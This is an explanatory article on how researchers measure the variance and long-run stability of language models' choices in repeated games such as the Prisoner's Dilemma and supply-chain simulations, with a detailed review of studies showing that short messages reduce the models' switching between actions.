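# Variance and long-run stability of language models' choices in repeated multi-agent games

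## Repeated games and how language models play them

In a repeated game, the same players play a game many times and can see each other's past choices. Game theorists use repeated games to model continuing relationships, such as two firms that set prices every week or two countries that keep or break a fishing agreement. In recent years, researchers have also had large language models play these games to learn how a model behaves when its situation depends on what other models do. A round is one simultaneous set of choices, and a run is one complete play from the first round to the last. Two runs with the same model, prompt and payoffs can end very differently.

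### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and many times

Most of the experiments use the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and score points as follows (the row player's points come first).

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting always earns more, so two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

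A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone to cooperation gets 0 instead of 1. Players who both cooperate get 3 each, but either could get 5 by defecting alone, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and seem to have seen theirs as a counterexample to the idea that a game's Nash equilibria are its natural solutions.

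In a repeated game, a strategy can depend on what has already happened. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Player recounts in *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* that it was the most successful strategy in Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated game. A harsher strategy cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever.

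The harsh strategy shows why cooperation can be an equilibrium. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability 70%. Against an opponent who plays it, a player who always cooperates expects 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10 points. A player who defects at once gets 5 points now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + 0.7/(1 − 0.7), or about 7.3. With these payoffs, always cooperating is better than defecting at once when the continuation probability is above one half.

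The general result is the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states that an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game can produce any feasible outcome that gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it, provided that players care enough about the future. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that lowest payoff is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less. Permanent cooperation (3 each), taking turns exploiting each other (2.5 each on average), and alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection (2 each on average) all give more. In the simplest proof, everyone follows an agreed pattern, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to its lowest payoff forever.

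The first of the theorem's two consequences for experiments concerns the last round. If both players know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. The threat of punishment then has no force in the round before, and so on back to the start. Fudenberg and Maskin note that with a fixed horizon the only equilibrium is defection throughout. Experimenters therefore often hide the horizon or state a chance of continuing. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, stated the 70% chance of continuing in their prompt but ran every game for 30 rounds. If that chance were real, a game would last that long about once in 31,000 plays, so by the later rounds the history in the prompt is very unlikely under the odds stated above it.

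The other consequence is that theory does not predict a single outcome. Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, chose the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for this reason, arguing that its infinitely many equilibria leave the most room for play to drift. That is a reasonable choice of test, but the theorem describes players who respond optimally to each other. It does not establish that a language model is playing any equilibrium.

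### One round, as a language model plays it

A language model plays the game entirely through text. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) includes its prompts in full. In the version without messages, a round goes like this.

1. A standing instruction describes the situation, gives the payoffs for each pair of actions, calls the actions A and B, and sets the goal of the highest possible total score. The game's name does not appear.
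2. A shorter prompt reports the last round: what this agent chose, what the other chose, the points earned and the running total. It then asks for one letter. Earlier rounds remain above it in the conversation.
3. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If A has probability 0.56 and B 0.24, with the rest spread over other tokens, the model's relative preference for A is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.24), or 70%.
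4. The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities and reads it as the action. If it finds neither letter in the reply, it records an error and enters B.
5. Once both agents have chosen, the program scores the round and writes the result into both agents' next prompts.

An agent's policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to its possible actions in each situation. Here, the policy consists of the model and its prompt. The model's weights stay fixed during play, so anything that looks like learning from one round to the next must come through the text the model reads.

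Temperature controls how random the draw in step 4 is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. A preference of 70 to 30 at temperature 1 becomes about 74 to 26 at 0.8 (the setting Lorè and colleagues used), about 84 to 16 at 0.5, and about 60 to 40 at 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

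Other designs let the model write before it chooses. Tirapongprasert and Dube's group, for instance, ask the model to think step by step and then write a line with its action. Each word of the reasoning is then sampled at random, so a chance difference in wording early on can lead to a different choice, even if the final letter is nearly certain given the text before it.

### How one unlikely sample changes the rest of a run

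Even if two agents each cooperate with probability 0.99 as long as nobody has defected, about 45% of their 30-round runs will include at least one defection. The agents make 60 choices in a run, and the chance that all 60 are cooperative is 0.99 to the 60th power, or about 55%. After the first defection, both agents respond to a history that includes it, rather than one of unbroken cooperation.

The rest of the game depends on how the policy reacts to that history. If both agents defect forever after the first defection, a slip in round 6 leaves them with 44 and 39 points, compared with 90 each in a run without a slip. The same slip in round 25 leaves them with 82 and 77. The agents are the same in both runs, which differ only in when an improbable token was sampled. Tit-for-tat reacts more mildly but does not recover either. After a single slip, each player copies the other's last move,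 so one defects in odd rounds and the other in even ones, and each averages 2.5 points per round. Lorè and colleagues point out that two tit-for-tat players alternate in this way after any uneven start.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe a run of this kind between two copies of Gemma-3-12B-it, a 12-billion-parameter open-weight model, at temperature 0.6 and without messages. The copies cooperated until round 6, when one defected to "probe the opponent's strategy", according to its written reasoning. The other retaliated after the first had gone back to cooperating, and their choices stayed out of step. By round 20 both copies' reasoning dismissed any return to cooperation, and they defected together through round 30. This is a single run, chosen as an illustration. The experimenters also reversed each intended action with probability 0.1, so later accidental reversals may well have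 helped keep the two from cooperating again.

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) tested how GPT-4 reacts to a single defection by pairing it with a scripted opponent that defected once and cooperated in every round after that. GPT-4 never cooperated again, so that one defection determined all its later choices. OpenAI has since replaced that model, and the result may not hold for current ones.

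### Sources of variability

When two runs differ, or one agent's choices fluctuate within a run, the cause may be random sampling, the text the model reads, or the model's weights.

Sampling noise is the part of the variance that comes from the random draw. An experimenter can measure it by rerunning the same model on the same prompts at the same temperature, and can nearly remove it by setting the temperature to 0, though small differences in hardware arithmetic may remain. Lorè and Heydari did so with four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, playing 100 runs of ten rounds in each of six framings of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same trajectory in all 100 runs of a framing, so run-to-run variance was zero. In five of the six framings, however, the trajectory was highly unstable, with cooperation jumping up and down from round to round. Because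 these jumps were identical in every run of a framing, they are a regular response of the policy to its own history rather than an effect of the random draw.

In the sixth framing, where the two players were colleagues on a project, the same model at the same temperature was perfectly steady, although only the story around the payoffs had changed. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) gives a cruder example of sensitivity to wording, a prompt that praises defecting as a strategy, which would probably bias everything that followed. Models are sensitive to history in the same way, since past rounds are part of the prompt. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, had ten copies of GPT-3.5, a model now well out of date, play games of 20 rounds, with five runs per game, and found that its choices mostly followed the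 outcome of the previous round. The layout of the prompt may also matter. Lorè and colleagues never swapped the labels A and B or the order of the payoffs, and they list the effect of doing so as an open question about their results.

Trained policies still differ when sampling randomness is removed and the prompts are identical. In Lorè and Heydari's temperature-0 runs without messages, Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 2 9B were steady in all six framings and Granite 3.3 8B in none, although the models are close in size. Copies of a single model can also differ after the same training if they have different seeds, the random starting conditions of a training run. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with eight seeds by a method meant to produce reciprocal cooperation. In each of two negotiation games, two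 of the eight runs produced a model that took the short-term selfish action every round.

During play, these causes reinforce each other. A token sampled by chance in round 3 is part of the history in round 4, and a policy that reacts strongly to history will turn a small random variation into a large difference.

### How training changes a policy

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on example prompts paired with the responses the trainer wants. For each token of an example response, it adjusts the weights to make that token more probable given the text before it. To teach tit-for-tat, a trainer would collect records of games in which a player follows it and train the model on that player's moves. The model learns to imitate the mix of moves in its data, so if the example player cooperates in 70% of the cases that look alike to the model, the best fit is a policy that cooperates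 with probability 0.7 in those cases. The points earned in the games affect training only if the trainer used them to choose the examples.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the rewards it earns by playing the game, without example responses. Training makes a choice more probable if it led to more reward than expected and less probable if it led to less. The difference between the actual and expected reward is called the choice's advantage. In a repeated game, the relevant reward is the sum from that round onwards, usually with later rounds weighted somewhat less, so a defection that earns 5 now but brings retaliation later can have a negative advantage. Training is harder when several agents are learning, because each agent's expected reward depends on the policies of the others, which are also changing.

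GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning that gets its "expected" reward by comparison. Instead of training a second network to predict rewards, it samples a group of attempts at the same task and scores each against the rest. Piche and colleagues adapt this to repeated games by playing K complete games from the same random starting conditions. The advantage of the choice made in round t of game k is then

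A(k, t) = G(k, t) − the average of G(m, t) over the other K − 1 games,

where G is the agent's reward from round t to the end. Suppose that four games of ten rounds give an agent 30, 24, 24 and 18 points in all. Counted from the first round without discounting, the opening choices get advantages of +8, 0, 0 and −8. Training then strengthens what the agent did at the start of the 30-point game and weakens what it did at the start of the 18-point game. If all four games had scored the same, there would be nothing to learn from them. The other player's points do not enter unless the experimenter adds them to the reward.

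### Larger games, and what it means to settle

Two further games have more players. In the supply-chain game, firms form a chain from shop to factory. Each week, every firm orders stock from the next firm up the chain, which has to meet that demand. Each firm tries to avoid both running out of stock and holding too much.

In the minority game, many players choose between two options at the same time, and those who pick the less popular one win. The game is closely related to the El Farol Bar game in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, where going to the bar beats staying at home only if no more than 60% of the players go.

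For each of these games, one can ask whether play settles, whether it settles into the same pattern in every run, and whether that pattern is good for the group. The answers are independent of each other. Tit-for-tat players who alternate between cooperating and defecting after a slip have settled, since their next moves are predictable, but they share 5 points a round instead of the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation. A model might cooperate throughout in half its runs and defect throughout in the other half. Play then settles in every run, but no run produces the average of 2 points per player per round. Two agents that always defect settle into the same pattern in every run, but earn only 1 point each per round.

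## How variance and stability are measured

Some measures of stability compare rounds within a run, and others compare whole runs. The same games can look perfectly stable on one measure and highly unstable on another, so a claim that a model is "stable" means little without the name of the measure.

### The switching rate

The switching rate S is the share of adjacent rounds in which an agent changes its action:

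S = number of changes / (T − 1),

where T is the number of rounds. A ten-round run has nine transitions from one round to the next, so an agent that changes its action three times has S = 3/9, or 33%. Lorè and colleagues use S as their main measure and pool the two agents, so each of their runs contributes 18 transitions.

If an agent's habits stay the same throughout a run, its expected switching rate depends on two quantities. One is p, the share of rounds in which it plays action A. The other is r, the correlation between its actions in adjacent rounds, which is positive if the agent tends to repeat itself, zero if each choice is independent of the last, and negative if it tends to change. The relation is

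S = 2p(1 − p)(1 − r).

If a model chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, and its choices are independent, the chance of an A followed by a B is p(1 − p), and the chance of a B followed by an A is the same. The chance of switching between consecutive rounds is therefore 2p(1 − p). If consecutive choices have correlation r, the chance becomes 2p(1 − p)(1 − r).

If an agent chooses independently each round with a fixed probability p, its expected switching rate S is therefore 2p(1 − p). This is 0.42 when p is 0.7 and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is 0.5. A higher expected rate requires a negative r, which means that playing an action makes the agent less likely to play it in the next round.

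The bound applies to averages over many runs. In a single ten-round run, an agent that flips a fair coin has a 50% chance of switching in at least five of its nine transitions. Its chance of switching in at least eight is about 2%, so coin flipping cannot explain a large sample in which most agents switch that often. When S is below one half, it does not determine the sign of r on its own. A switching rate of 36% implies r = 0.28 for an agent that plays A half the time, but r = −0.125 for one that plays A 80% of the time.

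Here are four ways of playing ten rounds that all average 50% A.

| Play | Actions | Changes | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation | A B A B A B A B A B | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Coin flips | Different in each run | 4.5 of 9 on average | 50% |
| One lasting change | A A A A A B B B B B | 1 of 9 | 11% |
| Split population | Half the agents always play A, half always B | 0 of 9 | 0% |

The average share of A alone does not distinguish these, but S does. However, S measures only whether an agent repeats its last action, not how predictable its play is. An agent that plays A A B B A A B B A A switches in four of nine transitions, about as often as a coin flipper, although its play is completely regular. Strict alternation has the highest possible S, but every move is predictable once the pattern is known. S also counts a sensible response to the other player's behavior in the same way as an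 aimless change.

To tell regular alternation from irregular switching, Lorè and colleagues add a measure called period-two adherence. It is the share of rounds, from the third onwards, in which the agent's action matches its action two rounds earlier but differs from its action in the previous round. Strict alternation scores 1, coin flips average 0.25, and a repeating A A B B pattern scores 0.

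Researchers also record whether two alternating agents are in phase (both play A, then both play B) or in antiphase (one plays A while the other plays B), which helps identify why they alternate. Two tit-for-tat players can alternate only in antiphase, so agents that alternate in phase are not playing tit-for-tat.

### Probability drift and action uncertainty

An agent may switch because its probabilities have changed since the last round, or because they are the same and the random draw happened to come out differently. If the experimenter can read the model's token probabilities, the two causes can be separated. Let p₁ be the probability of A in one round and p₂ the probability of A in the next. The chance that two independent draws differ is

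E = p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ = (p₂ − p₁)² + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)].

The squared term, probability drift, measures how much the policy has changed. The term in brackets, action uncertainty, measures the randomness in the two draws. If the probability of A falls from 0.9 to 0.1, drift contributes 0.64 and uncertainty contributes 0.18, so the agent switches with probability 0.82. If the probability stays at 0.5, drift is zero and the agent switches with probability 0.50 because of uncertainty alone.

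Lowering the temperature reduces the uncertainty in each choice, but it doesn't always reduce switching between rounds. Suppose an agent's probability of choosing an action alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 from one round to the next. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moves these probabilities to about 0.99 and 0.01, and expected switching rises from 0.82 to about 0.98. If the probability instead stays at 0.7 every round, the same change moves it to about 0.84, and expected switching falls from 0.42 to about 0.26. A model can therefore alternate even at temperature 0 if its preferred action changes from round to round.

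Lorè and colleagues measured the split by replaying 38,400 recorded decisions from games with messages, asking the model for one token each time, and reading the probabilities of A and B. They changed the message immediately before the choice and kept the earlier history fixed. The result is therefore the switching rate that the policy implies along a fixed history, and the rate in live play can differ because play can depart from that history. The method suits a model that answers with a single letter much better than one that reasons at length first, because the reasoning may settle the choice before the model reaches the letter.

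### Error around a smoothed cooperation curve

Lorè and Heydari measured stability from the average of all agents. For each model and framing, they computed the share of agents that cooperated in each of the ten rounds and fitted a smooth curve to the ten points. The fitting method, LOWESS (locally weighted scatterplot smoothing), estimates the curve at each round from nearby rounds and gives closer ones more weight. Their bandwidth of 0.4 means that each estimate draws on the nearest four of the ten points. The measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE) between the points and the curve:

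RMSE = √( average over rounds of (observed share − smoothed share)² ).

The value is low when average cooperation changes smoothly and high when it jumps from round to round. A steady slide from full cooperation to full defection has almost no error, so it counts as stable.

The drawback is that opposite movements cancel out in the average. If all agents alternate between A and B in phase, the average jumps between 100% and 0% and the RMSE is about 0.52, the value Lorè and Heydari report for Qwen 2.5 7B's unstable runs at temperature 0. If half the agents start with A and the other half with B, the average is 50% in every round and the RMSE is zero, although every agent still switches every round. This can happen when the two agents in each pair play opposite actions, or when they play the same action but half the pairs start with A and half with B. The RMSE would also be only 0.02 to 0.03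 for 200 agents that chose by coin flip.

Two studies from the same laboratory appear to conflict. At temperature 0.8 and without messages, Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 2 9B had errors below 0.1 in every framing, and Lorè and Heydari describe both as highly stable. In the same game at the same temperature, Lorè and colleagues found that both models switched in roughly half of all transitions. Both can be correct because the first result describes the population's average and the second describes individual agents.

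Average curves can hide other differences too. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared nine open-weight models with people who had played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbors in a network. They continued with a Llama 4 model because its average curve was closest to the human one. On a grid of 625 players, the correlation between the two curves was 0.61, but the correlation between their round-to-round changes was only 0.28. Individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 0.17 among people and 0.07 among the model's copies. The averages are similar partly because the experimenters chose the model for that similarity, so the narrow spread between individuals, which was not a selection criterion, is more informative.

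The same group also measured persistence by predicting each round's cooperation rate from the previous one:

cₜ = a + φcₜ₋₁ + noise.

A φ near 1 means that high rounds tend to follow high rounds, a φ near 0 means that the last round barely helps predict the next, and a negative φ suggests that high and low rounds alternate. Because c is again a population average, opposite movements cancel out here too.

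### Differences between runs

Strict alternation has the highest possible switching rate, but if every run starts with A, all runs are identical. In the split population nobody ever switches, yet one run may consist entirely of A and the next entirely of B. Run-to-run variance captures this second kind of difference. For an outcome x, such as a score or a cost, recorded in R runs with identical settings, it is

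Var(x) = average over runs of (x in this run − mean of x over all runs)².

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation by the mean, so that experimenters can compare outcomes of different sizes. A standard deviation of 400 is 10% of an average cost of 4,000 but 40% of an average cost of 1,000. The coefficient is unusable when the mean is near zero, as it may be when gains and losses cancel. It also rises when the average cost falls and the standard deviation stays the same, even though outcomes are no less reliable in absolute terms.

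Neither figure shows whether the spread comes from many moderate differences or from one disastrous run. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the most expensive of its 30 runs. The cost of the worst run is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on the number of runs. A failure that occurs in 2% of runs has about a 55% chance of not appearing in a set of 30.

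In a supply chain, the experimenter can calculate the variance separately for each firm and each week. Let q(k, t) be the order that firm k places in week t, with firms numbered from the shop upwards. Long and colleagues define two ratios:

Ψ(k, t) = Var over runs of q(k, t) / Var over runs of q(k − 1, t)

Φ(k, t) = Var over runs of q(k, t + 1) / Var over runs of q(k, t).

Ψ compares the variance of a firm's orders across runs with that of the next firm down the chain in the same week. If a shop's order in week 15 has a variance of 4 and the wholesaler's has a variance of 12, Ψ is 3. Φ compares the variance of a firm's orders in one week with that of its orders the week before. Agent bullwhip is the term for growth in this variance, either up the chain or from one week to the next.

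The name comes from the classical bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely from week to week the further a firm is from the customer. The classical measure is a ratio of variances over weeks within a single run, so a factory that places the same fluctuating orders in every run can show a strong classical bullwhip with no run-to-run variance. Published figures also differ in scale. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides standard deviations instead of variances, so an amplification that it would report as 3 is 9 as a ratio of variances.

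A ratio does not show how large the variance is. An increase from 0.01 to 0.04 is a fourfold amplification but has no practical effect. The ratio is also undefined when the lower firm always places the same order. Ratios from 30 runs are imprecise. If two firms' orders were independent and normally distributed with the same true variance, about 95% of the measured ratios would fall between 0.48 and 2.1. A single ratio of 1.5 is therefore weak evidence of amplification, much weaker than a consistent rise over many weeks and firms.

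### Separating outside demand from the agents' decisions

If customer demand differs between runs, orders will differ even if the agents follow a fixed rule. The law of total variance separates this part from the agents' own contribution. With D standing for the sequence of customer demand,

Var(q) = Var over D of (mean of q given D) + mean over D of (Var of q given D).

The first term measures how much the average order depends on demand, and the second measures the spread among runs with the same demand.

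Suppose demand is calm in half the runs and surges in the other half. With calm demand, a wholesaler's orders average 8 with a variance of 4, and with a surge they average 12 with a variance of 16. Each average is 2 away from their midpoint, so the first term is 4. The second term is the average of the two variances, or 10. The total variance is 14, and about 70% of it would remain if demand never differed between runs.

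Estimating both terms requires several runs for each of several demand sequences. A simpler design gives every run the same demand, which makes the first term zero. Long and colleagues did this, and in one experiment they held demand at four cases every week. Any remaining spread must come from the agents, but the spread in one firm's orders may be caused by another firm. A factory's orders may vary because its own policy is erratic or because the distributor sends it different orders in each run. To find the source, an experimenter could replace the distributor with a fixed rule and measure the factory again.

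### Spread across training seeds and distance from equilibrium

The same law applies to trained models, with the training seed in place of demand. One term is the variance between the average results of models trained with different seeds, and the other is the average variance between runs of a single model. Suppose eight models are trained, each with a different seed. Six always cooperate with their copies and earn 3 points a round, and two always defect and earn 1 point. The variance between runs of any one model is zero, so an experimenter who trained with only one seed would find no variability, even over a thousand games.

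Each seed takes a lot of compute, and small numbers of seeds give rough estimates. In each of Piche and colleagues' negotiation games, two of the eight models were greedy, which is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%. With so few seeds, listing every seed's result is more informative than giving an average with an error bar.

Distance from equilibrium measures something different from spread. In a game played once, it is the most that any player could gain by changing only its own strategy:

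distance = largest value over players of (best payoff from changing alone − actual payoff).

The distance is zero at a Nash equilibrium. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual defection has a distance of 0 and mutual cooperation has a distance of 2 (5 − 3). A smaller distance therefore does not mean a better result.

In a repeated game, the calculation requires knowing how the other agent would respond to moves that nobody made, which a record of play does not show. Experimenters can pair a model with scripted opponents and measure how much those opponents gain, but this gives only a lower limit, since a cleverer opponent might gain more. Because of the folk theorem, there is also no single equilibrium to measure from. Zhao and colleagues calculate a related quantity for a stock-keeping task with one decision-maker. They work out the best orders in hindsight from the actual demand and delivery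 times, then measure the distance between these and the model's orders as the square root of the summed squared differences. The optimum is well defined in this task because no other player responds to the model's orders.

### Why tests resample whole runs

Most of these studies estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap. The software draws 100 runs at random with replacement from the 100 recorded, so some appear several times and others not at all. It recalculates the measure on that sample, repeats this 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

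Each draw must take a whole run, with both agents and every round, because observations within a run are not independent. The agents respond to each other, and each round depends on earlier ones. Suppose both agents alternate throughout in 50 of 100 runs and never switch in the other 50. The data contain 1,800 transitions but only 100 independent observations, one per run. Treating the transitions as independent gives a standard error for S of 1.2 percentage points instead of the correct 5.

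Non-independence matters more in some real data than in others. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, had groups of eight copies of a Qwen3 model with 122 billion parameters talk for 30 rounds, then gave them a personality questionnaire unrelated to the conversation. Counting the eight as independent overstated the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.91, so in the worst case eight agents carried about as much information as four, but in some conditions there was no overstatement. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), resampling pairings of models before resampling their conversations made intervals about 1.5 times as wide.

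The bootstrap should resample runs when the claim is about one model with one prompt. When the claim is about a training method, it has to resample training seeds, because more games with the same trained model don't show what another seed would produce. At temperature 0, the bootstrap can fail altogether. Lorè and Heydari's 100 identical runs give an interval from 0.5236 to 0.5236, but only because there was no random sampling, so the interval doesn't show that the result is certain. Changing the wording of a prompt can still change the result a lot. At temperature 0.8, a thorough rewording lowered Qwen's RMSE in the business framing from 0.41 to 0.13.

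Very few runs are not enough for a conventional significance test. A permutation test measures how often randomly relabeling the runs would produce a difference as large as the observed one. With three runs in each of two conditions, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, as Zheng and colleagues note. For estimates of average behavior, *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of games that mix shared and conflicting interests, suggests that 30 to 50 runs per pairing are often enough. Its model rankings after 30 runs correlated above 0.95 with those after 50, although the 50 include the first 30, which makes close agreement likely. Measuring rare failures takes many more runs.

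Studies with many comparisons also need a correction for chance findings. Lorè and colleagues compared play with and without messages in 96 combinations of model, game and framing. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of the 96 would appear significant even if messages had no effect, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant.

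### Short runs and good outcomes

Adding more runs does not compensate for runs that are too short. A thousand ten-round runs give a precise estimate of behavior in the first ten rounds but no direct evidence about the hundredth. Lorè and colleagues acknowledge that nine round-to-round transitions cannot distinguish a lasting cycle from one that would have ended later. If alternating agents had a 5% chance of stopping after each round, about 60% would still be alternating after ten rounds, but almost all would have stopped by round 100.

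Rare events are also less likely to appear in short runs. With the 1% chance of an unprovoked defection used earlier, 18% of ten-round runs will contain one, compared with 87% of 100-round runs. Totals also do not always grow in proportion to run length. In the supply-chain game, Long and colleagues report an average cost for GPT-5 mini of 2,142 over 20 weeks and 3,927 over 25 weeks, an 83% increase in cost for a 25% increase in length.

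Finally, the measures of stability don't depend on whether the outcome is good. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that alternate in phase have S = 100% and average 2 points a round, while two agents that always defect have S = 0 and average 1 point.

Lorè and Heydari argue that stability is valuable even when a system behaves badly, because engineers can correct consistent behavior. This is plausible for a system under active supervision, but their experiments do not test whether a consistently bad policy is easier to correct. The argument also applies more to predictability than to a low switching rate, since an agent that strictly alternates between actions is as predictable as one that never switches. Lorè and colleagues report the frequency of each action and the points earned alongside S, so readers can see whether agents have become steadier, better off, or both.

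## Switching between actions within a game

Some small language models change their action in nearly every round of a repeated game, but they switch much less often if they can first send each other a short message. Both findings come from a laboratory at Northeastern University, which published one study in February 2026 and a larger one in September. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because they don't change the payoffs and a player can announce one action and take another. In theory, the messages may have no effect on play, since players with opposed interests have little reason to believe each other.

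### Messages in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the February study, Lorè and Heydari compared silent games with games in which both agents sent one sentence before each choice. Each of four open-weight models (Gemma 2 9B, Granite 3.3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B) played copies of itself in six framings: a neutral one, rival firms, companies negotiating environmental policy, friends, colleagues, and nations. For each combination of model and framing, they ran 100 ten-round games with messages and 100 without.

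At temperature 0.8, messages lowered the error around the smoothed cooperation curve in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and framing. Seventeen of these decreases were significant, and no increase was significant. For Qwen in the business framing, the error fell from 0.41 to 0.005. The error changed much less for Falcon and Gemma because their average curves were already smooth.

The pattern held up fairly well when the experimenters changed the prompt. After a light rewording, 15 combinations still had a significant decrease. After a thorough rewording, 12 did, and Gemma's error rose significantly in the framing with colleagues. One-word messages produced 13 significant decreases, none in Falcon.

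At temperature 0, Qwen and Granite alternated in 11 of their 12 combinations without messages, and adding messages brought the error to exactly zero in nine of those. The results include two exceptions, Qwen as a firm (0.10) and Granite in environmental policy (0.06), although Lorè and Heydari write that the instability disappeared in every framing. In the framing with friends, messages raised the error of the two steady models, Falcon from 0 to 0.43 and Gemma from 0 to 0.05. At temperature 0, each of these figures describes a single course of play.

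The February study also placed 50 agents in networks, where each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbors. Each agent chose its actions toward all its neighbors in one reply and sent them all the same message. The networks had random links, a few highly connected hubs, or a dense core with a sparse periphery, and each model played on ten networks of each type. Full-sentence messages changed the error by at most 0.02, compared with 0.32 for Qwen in neutral pairs. One-word messages raised the error significantly in three of twelve cases and lowered it in two.

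Lorè and Heydari conclude that silence may be better than very short messages in a network, but ten networks and increases no larger than 0.024 are limited evidence for this. Opposite movements also cancel out in this measure, so the results do not show whether individual agents in a network alternate at all.

### Four games and 19,200 runs

The September study avoids this problem by measuring each agent's switching rate. Lorè and colleagues used the same four models and six framings but added three games. The table gives an agent's own points in each situation.

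| Game | Both play A | Only this agent plays A | Only this agent plays B | Both play B | Average if both alternate in phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Harmony | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

In Snowdrift, the best reply is the opposite of the other player's action. In Stag Hunt, the best reply is to match the other player. Both players earn the most when they both choose A, but a player who chooses A alone gets nothing. Harmony has no dilemma, since A earns more whatever the other player does.

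The study has 19,200 runs of ten rounds at temperature 0.8, with 100 runs for each combination of model, game and framing with messages and 100 without. The analysis excludes 39 runs because of unreadable replies. Switching averaged 63.8% without messages and 18.9% with them, a drop of 44.9 percentage points (95% interval 44.1 to 45.6). After correction for multiple testing, switching decreased significantly in 71 of the 96 comparisons and increased significantly in five. Across games, the drop ranged from 38.7 points in Stag Hunt to 51.6 in Snowdrift.

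The differences between models are much larger.

| Model | Switching without messages | With messages | Decrease in points | Significant decreases, of 24 | Significant increases, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.4% | 11.3% | 83.2 | 24 | 0 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 91.7% | 18.2% | 73.5 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.0% | 17.5% | 14.5 | 13 | 3 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37.0% | 28.6% | 8.3 | 10 | 2 |

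The overall average decrease of 44.9 points is not typical of any of these models. Qwen and Granite go from switching almost constantly to switching occasionally, while switching by Falcon and Gemma falls by about 11 points on average. A different set of four small models could have given a very different overall average.

All five increases in switching occurred in framings with friends or colleagues: Falcon among friends in Snowdrift and Harmony, Gemma among friends in Stag Hunt and Harmony, and Gemma among colleagues in Stag Hunt. In February, Lorè and Heydari had attributed Falcon's difficulty with the friends framing at temperature 0 to a conflict between a friendly setting and payoffs that reward defection. The later results fit this explanation poorly. Messages increased switching among friends for both models in Harmony, which has no such conflict, and reduced Falcon's switching among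 friends in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which does.

Across the four games, messages also raised scores by 0.40 to 1.04 points per round, and agents played A about 18 to 23 percentage points more often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where A means cooperation, both agents chose it in 72% of rounds with messages and 42% without.

### The two-round cycle

Qwen and Granite switch so often because they alternate strictly between A and B. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents changed their action at all nine opportunities. An agent that flips a fair coin would do so about once in 512 runs.

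Most of the pairs that alternated throughout did so in phase. Tit-for-tat would not produce this pattern, because two copies that play it either never switch or alternate in antiphase. In Harmony, both agents alternated throughout in 591 of Qwen's 600 silent runs and 498 of Granite's, and they were in phase in 73% and 59% of those runs, respectively.

Another explanation, that each agent gives the best reply to the other's last action, could account for only some of the alternation. In Snowdrift, two such agents would both switch every round if they opened with the same action, but would never switch if they opened with different ones. The explanation therefore doesn't cover the 69 of Qwen's 583 fully alternating Snowdrift pairs that alternated in antiphase, with the two agents always choosing opposite actions. Nor does it explain any alternation in Harmony, where the best reply is always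 A.

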